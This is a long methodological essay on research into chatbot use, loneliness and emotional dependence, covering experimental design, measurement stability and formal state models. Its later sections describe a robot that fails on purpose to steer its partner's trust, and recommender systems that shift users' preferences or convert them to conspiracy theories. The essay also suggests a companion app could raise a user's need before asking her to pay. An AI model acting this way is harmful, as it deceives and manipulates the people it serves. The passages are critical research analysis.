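Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead asked existing users to stop. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. It could miss other assistants used on a phone, so the researchers asked participants about that use.

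Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84.4% of participants, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether AI replaces everyday contact with people than of whether users depend on it emotionally.

| Outcome | Difference between groups, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.03 |
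| Social support, during the two weeks | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| In-person interactions, during the two weeks | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Loneliness, two weeks after the break | −0.16 | 0.02 |

The break had no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being. Some participants wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues instead of asking an AI. But only 7.7% of the written responses mentioned turning to people in this way, and 42.3% described little or no change in social life.

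The effect on loneliness is small. If scores were as spread out as in the March 2025 version of the OpenAI–MIT paper, a fall of 0.10 standard deviations would be about 0.08 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Dolan (2026) notes in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* that the researchers chose a sample size to detect a difference of at least 0.30 standard deviations. With the 500 people who finished, a true effect of 0.10 standard deviations would be statistically significant in a simple comparison of final scores only about one time in five.

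The main analysis is more precise because it uses several surveys from each person, but the 95% interval calculated from its p-value runs from about −0.19 to −0.01, which includes effects too small to matter. Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects that reach significance, because only their larger estimates are statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues originally planned to compare the final scores, adjusted for the first ones. They report that this analysis, with a correction for dropout, gave estimates of similar size and direction.

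Among people who finished, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group kept to their break. Of the 306 people assigned to the 14-day break, 214 (70%) finished and complied. Zhao and colleagues' comparison included people who didn't keep to their break, so the result probably understates the effect of fully giving up AI.

Dropout is a more serious problem because it differed between the groups. The final survey reached 85.9% of the 14-day group but 74.3% of the one-day group. People in the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for complying, compared with $5.71 in the one-day group, so they had more reason to stay in the study. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the 14-day break would seem to help more than it did.

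Uneven dropout probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but it could easily explain part of it. To produce the 0.10 difference in final scores, the extra people who left the one-day group would have had to end up about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, assuming the other dropouts were alike in both groups. Such a large gap seems unlikely. The researchers' adjustments help only if the scores and characteristics they recorded predict who left.

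### What starting, changing and stopping can each identify

| What researchers change | Experiments | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people start | Guingrich and Graziano; Fréget and colleagues | What happens to people asked to take up a chatbot? |
| How the chatbot behaves | Kirk and colleagues; Ibrahim and colleagues | Which behaviour changes how users feel? |
| Whether people stop | Zhao and colleagues | What happens to established users who give up AI? |

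Starting to use a chatbot and stopping may not have equal and opposite effects. A new user may keep calling her sister for months before turning to the chatbot instead. When she stops using it, her sister may no longer expect her calls. Zhao and colleagues found that people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer became less lonely during the break, while hours of daily use made no difference. They suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. But the researchers did not assign account age, and early adopters may differ from newer users in other ways.

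The French and American results agree in direction, since personal conversations with AI increased loneliness and a break from AI reduced it, but they concern different kinds of use. An office worker who stops asking ChatGPT about spreadsheets may become less lonely by asking a colleague instead, which has little to do with whether confiding in a chatbot makes someone lonelier.

The withdrawal experiment probably also missed the people most likely to suffer from losing a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues recruited only users willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The widower with his Replika character, for example, might refuse at any price. The experiment found no effect on emotional state, but that doesn't show that withdrawal is harmless for emotionally dependent people.

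### When the effect outlasts the break

The lasting effect on loneliness could mean that loneliness depends on more than how much somebody currently uses AI, or that participants didn't fully return to their old habits. At the follow-up, the 14-day group reported spending less time on AI than the one-day group. The usage records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference, but those estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference.

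Another explanation is that the break had a lasting effect. During her two weeks without ChatGPT, a woman might ask a neighbour for help with a form and start having coffee with him every Thursday. Her use of AI could then return to normal while her loneliness stayed lower. To predict her loneliness score, a researcher would need to know about the coffee or the earlier break as well as her current use.

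The estimated effect rose from 0.10 to 0.16, but the later estimate is too imprecise to tell whether the effect grew. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.30. If only 70% of the effect had remained after two weeks, it would be 0.07, still well within that range. Only 442 of the original 625 people answered the follow-up, so dropout may also have affected the later estimate more than the first.

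Participants' expectations could have produced a lasting difference too. People in the 14-day group knew they had given up ChatGPT, and many had probably heard that time away from screens is good for them. Even if they felt no different, they might have reported slightly less loneliness to justify the effort. At the follow-up, they also reported feeling more competent and autonomous, though neither increase had been significant at the end of the break. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these benefits may take time to develop, but participants might also have been proud of keeping to a difficult resolution.

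Zhao and colleagues gave the comparison group a one-day break partly to make the purpose of the study harder to guess. This helps, but participants still knew whether their break lasted one day or fourteen. In Kirk's trial, each participant used only one version of the chatbot and could not compare it with others. People who wanted to please the researchers would have had little reason to report more attachment at a dose of 0.5 than at 1. The peak at a moderate dose is therefore harder to explain by participants' expectations than the drop in loneliness after a break.

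A better comparison for the two-week break would be a group paid the same $80 to give up something else they use every day, such as news sites. People in both groups could then feel proud of keeping a resolution, and they would have the same reason to finish the surveys. If only the people who gave up AI became less lonely, expectations and money would no longer be likely explanations.

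## How stable the scores are within a person

Two weeks without AI lowered loneliness by an average of about 0.08 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Nobody could spot a change that small in Nora's answers, because her score probably moves more than that between two ordinary Sundays. How much we can learn from one user's scores depends on how stable they are, and researchers use "stable" in four senses.

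A group's average score can stay the same while individual scores change. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed students at four Chinese colleges three times, about eight weeks apart. The 1,200 who completed every survey averaged 20.85, 20.85 and 21.08 on the ULS-8, a loneliness scale scored from 8 to 32. But the standard deviation rose from 4.14 at the second survey to 5.57 at the third, so some students must have become a good deal lonelier and others less lonely.

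People can also keep their rank when the average changes. If everybody's loneliness rises by half a point in December, the loneliest person is still the loneliest. Researchers measure this stability by correlating people's scores from two waves. In *Understanding Loneliness in Adolescence*, average loneliness did not change over a year in either of two samples, but the correlation was 0.47 in one and between 0.63 and 0.71 in the other.

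The correlation between two surveys depends on how much people differ from each other as well as how much each person's own score changes, so a high correlation doesn't mean that each person's score is stable. Suppose everyone's score varies randomly around their usual level with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The correlation between two surveys is 0.88 if people's usual levels have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but only 0.50 if their usual levels have a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

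Finally, the scale can keep its meaning from one wave to the next (measurement invariance).

### What the trial's carry-over shows

In the March 2025 version of the trial paper, Fang and colleagues report how strongly each first score predicted the final one. The last column below gives these figures as weekly rates, assuming the influence of the first score fades at a constant pace.

| Outcome | Weeks between scores | Carry-over | Carry-over per week |
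|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 4 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Socialization | 4 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Emotional dependence | 3 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Problematic use | 3 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

Other things equal, the carry-over gives an expected final score:

expected final score = final average + carry-over × (first score − first average)

If the averages don't change, someone who starts with a loneliness score of 3.22, one point above the average, should end at 3.10. Someone who starts one point above the average for dependence, at 2.45, should end at 2.21. This is called regression to the mean. It happens because high scorers include people whose scores were raised by measurement error and people who were having an unusually bad week, and neither is likely to recur to the same degree.

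Fang and colleagues caution that regression to the mean may affect their results. It could also easily mislead a company that offered a course on healthy habits to users who scored one point above the average for dependence. Those users' scores would fall by about 0.24 points in three weeks even if the course had no effect.

The lower stability of dependence scores doesn't prove that dependence changes faster than loneliness. Most participants scored near the bottom of the dependence scale, and when people differ so little, small changes in their answers affect their rank more. They had also used the chatbot for only a week when they first answered. In the meta-analysis *Rank-Order Stability of Relationship Satisfaction*, Buhler and Orth (2022) found a correlation of 0.76 for satisfaction with a romantic partner over an average of 2.3 years, after correcting for measurement error. Dependence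 on the chatbot had the same correlation after three weeks, before correction. Correcting it, with an assumed reliability of 0.90, would raise it only to about 0.84. But satisfaction with a partner becomes more stable as a relationship lasts, so people who have used Replika for years may have much steadier scores than the trial's beginners.

The loneliness figure is almost too high given the scale's reliability. Alpha for the ULS-8 was between 0.84 and 0.87 in Hu's three surveys. With a reliability of 0.85, random error alone should reduce the carry-over to about 0.85, even if nobody's loneliness changes. The scale may have been more reliable in the trial, and people may also repeat their errors. Someone with an unusual idea of what "outgoing" means probably has the same idea four weeks later, and this counts as error in alpha but as stability in the carry-over.

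The trial's statistical analysis could also have raised the figure. One of the March regressions seems to contain five rows for each participant. If those rows were successive scores, and the first score was used to predict itself as well as the later four, a carry-over of 0.85 would appear as (1 + 4 × 0.85)/5 = 0.88.

### A lasting trait or a slow fade

A carry-over of 0.88 fits two accounts of Nora's loneliness. She may have a fixed level, a trait, to which each survey adds some temporary noise. Or she may have no fixed level, and her loneliness each month is what remains of last month's plus the effect of whatever has happened since. The two accounts match for the first four weeks and differ after that. The last column shows a mixture of the two, in invented proportions.

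| Time between surveys | Fixed level | Slow fade | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 8 weeks | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 1 year | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

Whether a rise in loneliness disappears quickly or fades slowly matters for judging harm. Suppose a month with a chatbot raises Nora's loneliness by 0.2 points. If her loneliness has a fixed level and the increase is only noise around that level, the increase will be gone by the next survey. If it fades slowly, 0.12 points would still remain four months later.

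Long-running studies suggest a mixture of a fixed level and a slow fade. The one-year correlations among adolescents, from 0.47 to 0.71, are far above what a slow fade alone predicts and well below what a fixed level alone predicts. Across 75 longitudinal studies with 83,679 people, the rank order of loneliness was about as stable as that of personality traits. Those studies had at least a year between waves to exclude temporary fluctuations, so they can't show how much loneliness changes from week to week.

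Loneliness is least stable in young people. In *Long term patterns and risk factors of loneliness in young adults*, a German study, emotional loneliness in adolescence correlated at only 0.21 with emotional loneliness eight years later. Mothers' ratings of their children correlated similarly, at 0.26, so inconsistent self-reports probably don't fully explain the low correlation. *Stability and Change of Social and Emotional Loneliness Across the Life Span*, which analyses large Dutch and German panels, found that people's rank order tends to become more stable during young adulthood and then stays that way. Results from first-year students may therefore be a poor guide to the widower's loneliness.

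Even in later life, stable loneliness scores in most people can hide changes in others. *Trajectories of loneliness in later life* followed older people in England for ten years. About 37% had low loneliness throughout, a quarter had medium and about 9% had high. But 20% became slightly less lonely and 8% lonelier.

Researchers disagree more about how average loneliness changes with age. The 75 studies found little change from adolescence to the oldest ages, whereas *Do We Become More Lonely With Age?*, an analysis of nine studies with 128,118 participants, found that loneliness falls until midlife and rises again in old age. This disagreement hardly matters for a month of chatbot use, because the average changes so slowly. In *The socioeconomic consequences of loneliness*, average loneliness rose from 0.64 at age 12 to 2.43 at age 26 on a scale from 0 to 8, which is a large increase but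 only about 0.01 points a month.

### Splitting a score into trait, state and error

Latent state–trait theory gives a way to estimate how much of a score is lasting. Researchers split a questionnaire into two halves that measure the same thing, and write the score on either half as:

score = T + Sₜ + E

T is the person's lasting level, Sₜ is their departure from it at wave t, and E is the error in that half. Two waves with two halves each are enough to separate these three if the halves work equally well and the variances don't change. Different halves at different waves share only T, so their covariance (how much they rise and fall together) equals the variance of T, while two halves at the same wave also share S.

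Suppose each half has a variance of 0.70, and the covariance between halves is 0.56 within a wave and 0.49 between waves. Lasting differences between people (T) would then have a variance of 0.49, which is 70% of each half's variance. Temporary states (S) would have a variance of 0.56 − 0.49 = 0.07, or 10%, and error (E) would have a variance of 0.70 − 0.56 = 0.14, or 20%.

In this model, T includes anything that lasts as long as the study. If Tom divorced the week before a four-week trial, his loneliness from the divorce would count as part of his trait. The simple version also treats each week's state as unrelated to the last, although one bad week often follows another.

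The STARTS model (stable trait, autoregressive trait and state) adds a part that changes slowly:

Xₜ = T + Aₜ + Eₜ, where Aₜ = φ × Aₜ₋₁ + new influences

Aₜ is the slowly changing part, and φ is the share of it that survives to the next wave. Eₜ combines error with moods that affect only one survey. If the variances stay constant, the correlation between scores k waves apart is:

correlation = (variance of T + φᵏ × variance of A) / total variance

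The model has four unknowns, which are three variances and φ. Three waves give only three statistics to estimate them from, the variance of the scores and their covariances one and two waves apart. A fourth wave adds the covariance three waves apart, so estimating the model takes at least four waves. For the mixture in the earlier table, T accounts for 60% of the variance, A for 31% and E for 9%, and φ is 0.90 over four weeks.

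Four weekly surveys meet the minimum but are nearly useless for this purpose. The mixture predicts correlations of 0.902, 0.894 and 0.886 for surveys one, two and three weeks apart. A model with no lasting trait, in which A accounts for 91% of the variance and 99.1% of it survives each week, predicts the same three numbers. With 981 people, each correlation would be uncertain by at least 0.006, so no analysis could tell the models apart. For surveys a year apart, the mixture predicts a correlation of 0.68 and the model with no lasting trait predicts 0.57. Researchers who want to know whether loneliness is a trait therefore need surveys spread over many months.

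### Whether chatbot use and loneliness predict each other

Many researchers want to follow two quantities at once. The usual method is the cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each quantity from the previous values of both:

loneliness now = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier use + new influences

use now = c × earlier use + d × earlier loneliness + new influences

The coefficients a and c are carry-overs. A positive b seems to show that use makes people lonelier, and a positive d that loneliness makes them use the chatbot more. But both can be positive when neither is true. Suppose everyone has a fixed level of loneliness and a fixed level of use, each accounting for 80% of the variance in its score. If the fixed levels correlate at 0.5 and everything else is random, the two scores correlate at 0.40, and each correlates at 0.80 with itself at the next wave. The model then gives:

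b = (0.40 − 0.80 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.40²) ≈ 0.10

By the same calculation, d is also about 0.10. Use and loneliness each appear to increase the other, although neither affected anyone in the example. This happens because the earlier loneliness score is a noisy measure of a person's fixed level of loneliness, and her use provides a little more information about that level.

The random-intercept cross-lagged model deals with this by giving each person a usual level of her own:

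loneliness = wave average + usual level + departure

The researchers also split chatbot use into a person's usual level and departures from it, then apply the cross-lagged equations only to the departures. The coefficient b now indicates whether Nora is lonelier than usual after a period in which she used the chatbot more than usual. The model needs at least three waves because two give only one covariance over time for each quantity, which isn't enough to estimate both how much people's usual levels differ and how long departures last. The model leaves measurement error in the departures, which can hide weak effects.

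The distinction can change the result a great deal. *The socioeconomic consequences of loneliness* applied such a model to young people surveyed at 12, 18 and 26. Their usual loneliness was strongly correlated with a lower usual view of their own place in society (−0.80). Raw changes in the two measures between surveys were only weakly correlated (−0.16 to −0.12). Measurement error makes correlations between changes look weaker than they are, but the gap is very wide.

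*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, has four survey waves, enough for a random-intercept model. According to Hedrih, 2,149 adults from the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one survey. Of these, 979 answered all four and 466 answered three. The remaining third or so answered only one or two, so each contributed at most one change between surveys. Emotional isolation predicted more social use of chatbots at the next survey, and social use predicted more emotional isolation, but social use did not significantly predict less social connection.

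These results may not describe within-person change. The abstract reports that increased use predicted increased loneliness, which sounds like it compares each person with their own earlier level. But researchers also use this wording for ordinary cross-lagged models, in which an "increase" means scoring higher than someone with the same earlier score. The abstract doesn't specify the model, and if it was an ordinary cross-lagged one, fixed differences between people could explain part of the apparent influence in both directions, as in the example above.

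Folk and Dunn's questions about life events make the finding more credible. None of the events they asked about, such as moving house, starting a relationship or becoming a parent, was followed by more chatbot use. Breakups were followed by less social connection but not by more use, so they are a less likely common cause. A lost job or an illness could still affect both social connection and chatbot use.

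At each wave, 70% or more of participants reported no social use of chatbots, so the evidence about changes in use comes from a minority. The questions covered the previous four months, and people who feel isolated on the day of the survey may remember the whole period as lonelier than it was. The survey measured isolation with a single question, which is likely to be noisier than a scale of several questions. The abstract describes the measure of social connection as more stable. This could explain why chatbot use didn't predict it, since there is little change to predict when a person's score hardly moves.

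Hu's study shows the opposite association. Students who felt more supported by AI at the second survey were less lonely at the third, with a standardized coefficient of −0.17. From the first survey to the second, the coefficient was only −0.04 and not significant. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because feeling supported by a chatbot is different from using it often. A student who asks for advice once a week might feel well supported.

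Hu's results probably also mix differences between people with changes within them. An ordinary cross-lagged model fitted the data poorly until Hu let scores at the first survey predict the third directly, as one would expect if students had lasting traits. If each loneliness score depended only on the one before, a correlation of 0.7 between neighbouring surveys would imply 0.49 between the first and third. A lasting trait would keep that correlation higher. Hu tried the random-intercept model, but the software didn't find a stable solution. Three surveys provide little more information than such a model needs.

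Hu's study may also overstate the statistical significance of its results. Hu recruited whole classes but did not record which class each student was in. Classmates share teachers, friends and exam dates, so 1,200 students recruited this way provide less information than 1,200 unrelated students.

### How far one person's score has to move

Nora's doctor, if she had access to the questionnaires, would want to know whether Nora herself had become lonelier. The smallest reliable change is the difference between two scores that error alone would exceed only 5% of the time:

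smallest reliable change = 1.96 × SD × √(2 × (1 − reliability))

The formula includes a 2 because both scores contain error. With the standard deviation of 0.77 from the March 2025 version and an assumed reliability of 0.90, the result is 1.96 × 0.77 × √0.20, or about 0.68 points. To exceed that, Nora would have to answer six of the eight questions one step higher.

| Assumed reliability | Smallest reliable change, points | One-step changes needed |
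|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 8 |
| 0.85 | 0.83 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 0.68 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 0.48 | 4 |

Published alphas for the ULS-8 are mostly below 0.90, so 0.68 is probably optimistic. But errors that a person repeats at every survey cancel out when one score is subtracted from another, which would lower the threshold.

The effects that researchers find in groups are much smaller than the threshold for a reliable change in one person's score. In the March version, the effects on loneliness are about 0.02 to 0.04 points, and the threshold is 17 to 34 times as large. Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions in their revised abstract. Even the effect of the two-week break from AI is about a ninth of the threshold. In Hu's study, students who felt one standard deviation more supported scored 0.92 points lower on the 8-to-32 total, while a reliable change for one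 student would be about 4.5 points.

Comparing groups can reveal smaller effects than tracking one person, even when the groups are small. In Guingrich and Graziano's small Replika trial, a simple comparison of the two groups would detect an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations 80% of the time. One person's score has to move by 0.88 standard deviations just to reach the threshold.

Most of the change in the trial's loneliness scores may have been measurement error. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.77 at both the start and the end, and the two sets correlated at 0.88, individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.38 points. At a reliability of 0.90, measurement error alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.34 points. Subtracting the variances leaves real changes with a standard deviation of √(0.142 − 0.119), or 0.15 points, so only about a sixth of the variance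 in change would be real. Researchers who selected the participants whose loneliness scores rose most, to learn what made them vulnerable, would mostly get people whose scores rose because of measurement error.

Counting the people who pass the threshold has a similar problem. Among 981 participants whose loneliness hadn't changed, about 49 would pass it by chance, roughly 25 in each direction. If the chatbot had made ten people much lonelier, about 35 would appear to have worsened instead of about 25, but nobody could tell which ten the chatbot had affected.

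Surveying Nora more often would lower the threshold. If she answered four times before a change in her chatbot and four times afterwards, comparing the two averages would halve the threshold to 0.34 points, provided the errors in her scores were independent. This is still four times the average effect of the break from AI.

### Whether the questions keep their meaning

All these calculations assume that a score means the same thing each time. Researchers can write the answer to one question about dependence as:

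answer = ν + λ × need + error

λ is how much the answer to a question changes with the person's need for the chatbot, and ν is the answer they give at a fixed reference level of need. Invariance tests usually have three steps. The questions must form the same groups at each wave (configural invariance), λ must stay the same for each question (weak invariance), and so must ν (strong invariance). Researchers need all three to compare averages over time.

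If news of a planned shutdown made everyone score one item about losing the chatbot 0.9 points higher, although they needed it no more than before, the average score across the ADS-9's nine items would rise by 0.10 points. That equals the March coefficient for daily use. A small failure of measurement invariance could therefore shift scores by as much as the effects under study.

At least one questionnaire about chatbots has passed such a test over time. Hu adapted a 20-item scale of online support to ask about AI chat tools instead of people online, and it passed all three steps across the three surveys, as did the ULS-8. Hu tested the support scale using its four subscale scores and the ULS-8 using parcels, which are bundles of questions added together. If students begin to rate one question in a bundle higher and another lower, the total may stay the same, in which case the test will miss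 both shifts. Hu acknowledges that the test can't replace one that examines every question. The support scale also measures feeling supported by a chatbot, which Hu has not yet shown to be distinct from depending on it.

There is less evidence about dependence. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students*, a review, reports alphas of 0.87 to 0.92 for widely used scales and good agreement when people answer twice, but calls for more evidence on invariance and sensitivity to change. Agreement between two sittings doesn't show that a scale can detect change, because people would give the same answer each time to a question about where they were born, even if their dependence had changed.

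*Evolution of University Students' AI Dependency and Creativity* surveyed Chinese students in four waves, with different students in each. An invariance test on those data can show whether successive groups understood the questions alike, but not whether one student's understanding changed. The questions were also about relying on AI for schoolwork, such as losing confidence without it. *Connect With Me* measured something closer to attachment, using a 17-item scale of connectedness to Replika that participants completed in two successive weeks. Alpha was 0.90 and then 0.93, which shows that answers to the items were consistent with each other within each week, but participants could still have understood all the items differently by the second week.

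*Stability and Change of Social and Emotional Loneliness Across the Life Span* found that its loneliness questions were comparable across ages and over time in Dutch and German panels. There still seems to be no similar test of the ADS-9 with chatbot users, so researchers can be more confident that a change in loneliness scores is real than that a change in dependence scores is.

Answers can also change because people judge themselves by a new standard, a problem known as response shift. Nora might call two chats a week "often" in January but "rarely" in June, after months of nightly conversations. She might also start to think of dependence as losing sleep rather than wanting to talk. An invariance test can detect some of these shifts, but if every answer moves by a similar amount, the shift will look like a real change in dependence.

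One way to check the scores is to ask people whether they have changed. *Predictors of loneliness onset and maintenance in European older adults* compared such judgements with repeated scores during the COVID-19 pandemic. Of the people whose loneliness had risen according to the surveys, 42.5% said they had become lonelier, as did 36.0% of those who had been lonely at a steady level throughout. People may have misremembered how they used to feel, or changed what they meant by loneliness, and the comparison can't show which.

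Asking people the same questions repeatedly may also change their answers. Hu's students averaged 41.13 out of 80 for social anxiety at the first survey, 33.96 at the second and 34.62 at the third. The drop could reflect a tendency to report more distress the first time, but the first survey also took place in the second or third week of the semester, when students may have been more nervous about meeting people. Loneliness showed no such drop, so a correction that worked for one scale could distort the scores on another.

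Researchers could measure this effect by randomly assigning some participants to answer only the last survey. If this group scored the same as people who had answered every week, the earlier surveys probably made no difference on average. Individuals might still be affected. After being asked three Sundays in a row whether she would miss the chatbot, a participant like Nora might leave it closed that evening to find out.

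## Whether the scores can serve as state variables in a formal model

If a question on Sunday can change what Nora does that evening, so can the replies she gets from the chatbot during the week. A formal model describes such changes one step at a time with two equations:

next need = a × present need + b × chatbot's action + other influences

score = present need + error

Need here means how far Nora's need for the chatbot is above the average user's. Suppose it is 0.50 points, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1. Under the state equation (top line), her need rises to 0.55 after a week in which the chatbot encourages her to rely on it (an action of 1) and falls to 0.45 after a week in which it doesn't (an action of 0). The observation equation (bottom line) links her need to something researchers can see, such as a questionnaire score or a message.

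The state equation doesn't include last month's need. If Nora's need has fallen from 1.00 to 0.50 and Tom's has risen from zero to 0.50, the model gives both the same forecast. Need is a state variable only if that forecast is right for both of them. A chess position is almost a state in this sense, because the board determines nearly everything that can follow. But a player may castle only if the king and rook haven't moved, which the board doesn't show, so a chess program has to store that too. A dependence score may also leave out information that a model would have to store.

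### Acting on a hidden state

A chatbot can't observe Nora's need directly, so it would have to act on an estimate. The standard framework for this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which consists of the possible states, the available actions, the two equations and a reward for each outcome. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The system assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities, together called its belief, after every observation. It then picks the actions with the highest expected total reward.

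Chen et al. built a model of this kind for a robot that clears a table with a human partner. The hidden state is the partner's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The team gains 3 points if the robot moves a wine glass safely and loses 9 if the robot drops it. For a plastic bottle, the team gains 1 point if the robot succeeds and loses none if the robot drops it. If the partner steps in and moves the object, the team gets no points. Leaving the glass to the robot therefore gives a higher expected score than stepping in only if the robot's chance of success is above 75%.

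The best plan in this model is for the robot to move the bottles first, when people have little reason to step in, and leave the glass until they trust it. Chen et al. compared this plan with one that ignored trust and started with the glass. Under the trust-based plan, people stepped in for the glass 31% less often in an online experiment with 201 participants and 71% less often in a laboratory experiment with 20.

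The researchers then calculated a plan for a robot that would drop the glass nine times out of ten and could fail on purpose. This robot tries a fish can first. If the partner does not intervene, which suggests high trust, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles so that the partner will step in for the glass. The deception helps the partner because both have the same reward. A companion app could use the same method with subscription income as the reward, raising a user's need before asking her to pay. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes earlier work in which a robot that planned around trust used manipulation that harmed the relationship in the long run.

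### Models of users whom a system can change

The same mathematics can describe people's preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) models the users of a system that picks items for a feed. Each user has an internal state that includes her preferences and anything else that matters for her long-term behaviour. The state changes with each list of items, and the system has data only on her choices. In simulations, a recommender that maximised long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards one spot, and one that considered only the next choice did the same less strongly.

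Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a user's next choice from the whole record of lists and choices, using that record in place of a measurement of the user's internal state. The users were simulated and followed rules that guaranteed such a state existed.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines whose judgement a system should serve when it can change the person judging. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first, Bob would rate seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he believes them, he rates seeing more at 100. Over three steps, showing them every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points, while leaving him alone earns 30. A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him, although he would have objected beforehand.

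Adding Bob's state to the model makes this outcome predictable, but it doesn't settle whether the earlier or the later Bob should decide. Nora could similarly rate her nightly chats highly because she has come to need them. Even with a perfect measure of her dependence, a company would still have to decide what to do about it.

Some researchers have begun to build such models for language-model chatbots. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says she has been taking a new medication for two weeks. She may be worried about side effects, pleased with her progress or thinking of stopping, and each case calls for a different reply. The system estimates the user's hidden state and updates the estimate every turn. It favours replies that should reduce its uncertainty about that state and lead to the user responses it prefers. The paper reports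 better long-run outcomes and more accurate state estimates on tests based on healthcare counselling and motivational interviewing.

A system like this might ask Nora whether she would miss it, because her answer would be informative. But the question could make her think about missing it, which would change the state the system was meant to measure.

Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, add a penalty for replies that encourage dependence. Their system estimates a user's vulnerability from a written description of the user's goals, boundaries, stress and other traits. In 400 test examples, the estimates correlated at 0.67 with the correct values, so they accounted for about 45% of the variation in those values. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds because the examples were synthetic and the description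 itself included vulnerability.

The best version of the system scored 0.25 points higher than a baseline on a combined measure of reply quality. About four-fifths of the gain came from less coercive replies, and only about a tenth came from a lower risk of dependence. The dependence score is also a rating of the chatbot's reply, so it doesn't measure whether any user came to need the chatbot less.

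In a simulation, researchers can easily assign each user a state. In *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), each simulated student has a number for AI dependence. When the number reaches 0.40, the student sends a ready-made message saying that it feels calmest when chatting with the AI. The program that evaluates the conversation receives this message with its label, "dependence", and may raise the number again. The feedback loop therefore exists partly because the designers wrote it into the simulation. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), the hidden state is the task that the user wants done, which the researchers can specify exactly. Researchers cannot specify a real user's dependence this way, so they have to estimate it from her answers and behaviour.

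### One update of a dependence estimate

Suppose that a model forecasts Nora's dependence at 1.45, the average after a week of use in the March 2025 version of the paper by Fang and colleagues. The forecast has a variance of 0.10, so its typical error is √0.10, or 0.32 points. On Sunday she scores 2.00. The standard deviation of the scores in the March version was 0.73, so an assumed reliability of 0.90 gives an error variance of 0.10 × 0.73² = 0.053. The best estimate lies between the forecast and the score:

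weight of the score = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.053) = 0.65

new estimate = 1.45 + 0.65 × (2.00 − 1.45) = 1.81

The new estimate has a variance of (1 − 0.65) × 0.10 = 0.035, so its typical error is 0.19 points. Engineers call this method a Kalman filter and use it to track aircraft, whose radar readings also contain errors.

The result depends heavily on how good the forecast is. A variance of 0.10 assumes the forecast already uses some information about Nora. If it were based only on her being one of the trial's participants, the variance would be about 0.48, the score would get a weight of 0.90 and the estimate would be 1.95.

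The filter also assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which fits poorly for people near the bottom of the scale. If a user's forecast is 1.10, with the same variance of 0.10, more than a third of the curve lies below 1, the lowest possible score. Many of the trial's participants were in that range, so a model for them would need a different observation equation.

To use dependence scores as state variables, researchers have to accept four claims: they can infer the state quickly enough, the score tracks one quantity, the chatbot's actions move it, and its present value summarises the past.

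### Seventy-seven messages between questionnaires

The trial's participants sent about 11 messages a day, so a weekly questionnaire leaves about 77 messages between scores. Suppose Nora's need changes by a random amount of similar size each day, enough for the variance to grow from 0.035 back to 0.10 within a week.

| Time | Variance of the estimate | 95% margin, points |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, after the questionnaire | 0.035 | ±0.37 |
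| Wednesday | 0.063 | ±0.49 |
| Saturday | 0.091 | ±0.59 |
| Next Sunday, before the questionnaire | 0.100 | ±0.62 |

By Saturday, the model can hardly distinguish a user with an average score from one who is half a point above it. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (2025) models a user's emotions turn by turn, and its uncertainty also grows as the conversation gets longer. That model also assumes that a user's negative emotions fade towards neutral when the chatbot's support is effective. The assumption may be reasonable for judging replies, but it isn't evidence that talking to a chatbot calms people.

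A weekly score also can't show which reply had an effect. If Nora's need rises by 0.20 points, each of the 77 messages might have added 0.0026, or a single remark on Wednesday might have added the full 0.20. The chatbot would have to select its next reply without that information.

Researchers could learn more by combining data from many users. Suppose each encouraging reply adds 0.01 points to a user's score, and the number of such replies varies at random between users with a standard deviation of 10. One week's change in the scores of 981 people would then let researchers estimate the effect to within about 0.003 points. But this works only if the replies affect everyone alike, because if encouragement makes Nora more dependent and annoys Tom, the average describes neither of them. Carroll and colleagues make a similar assumption in the paper with Bob's example, where they propose learning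 how people change from a large and varied group.

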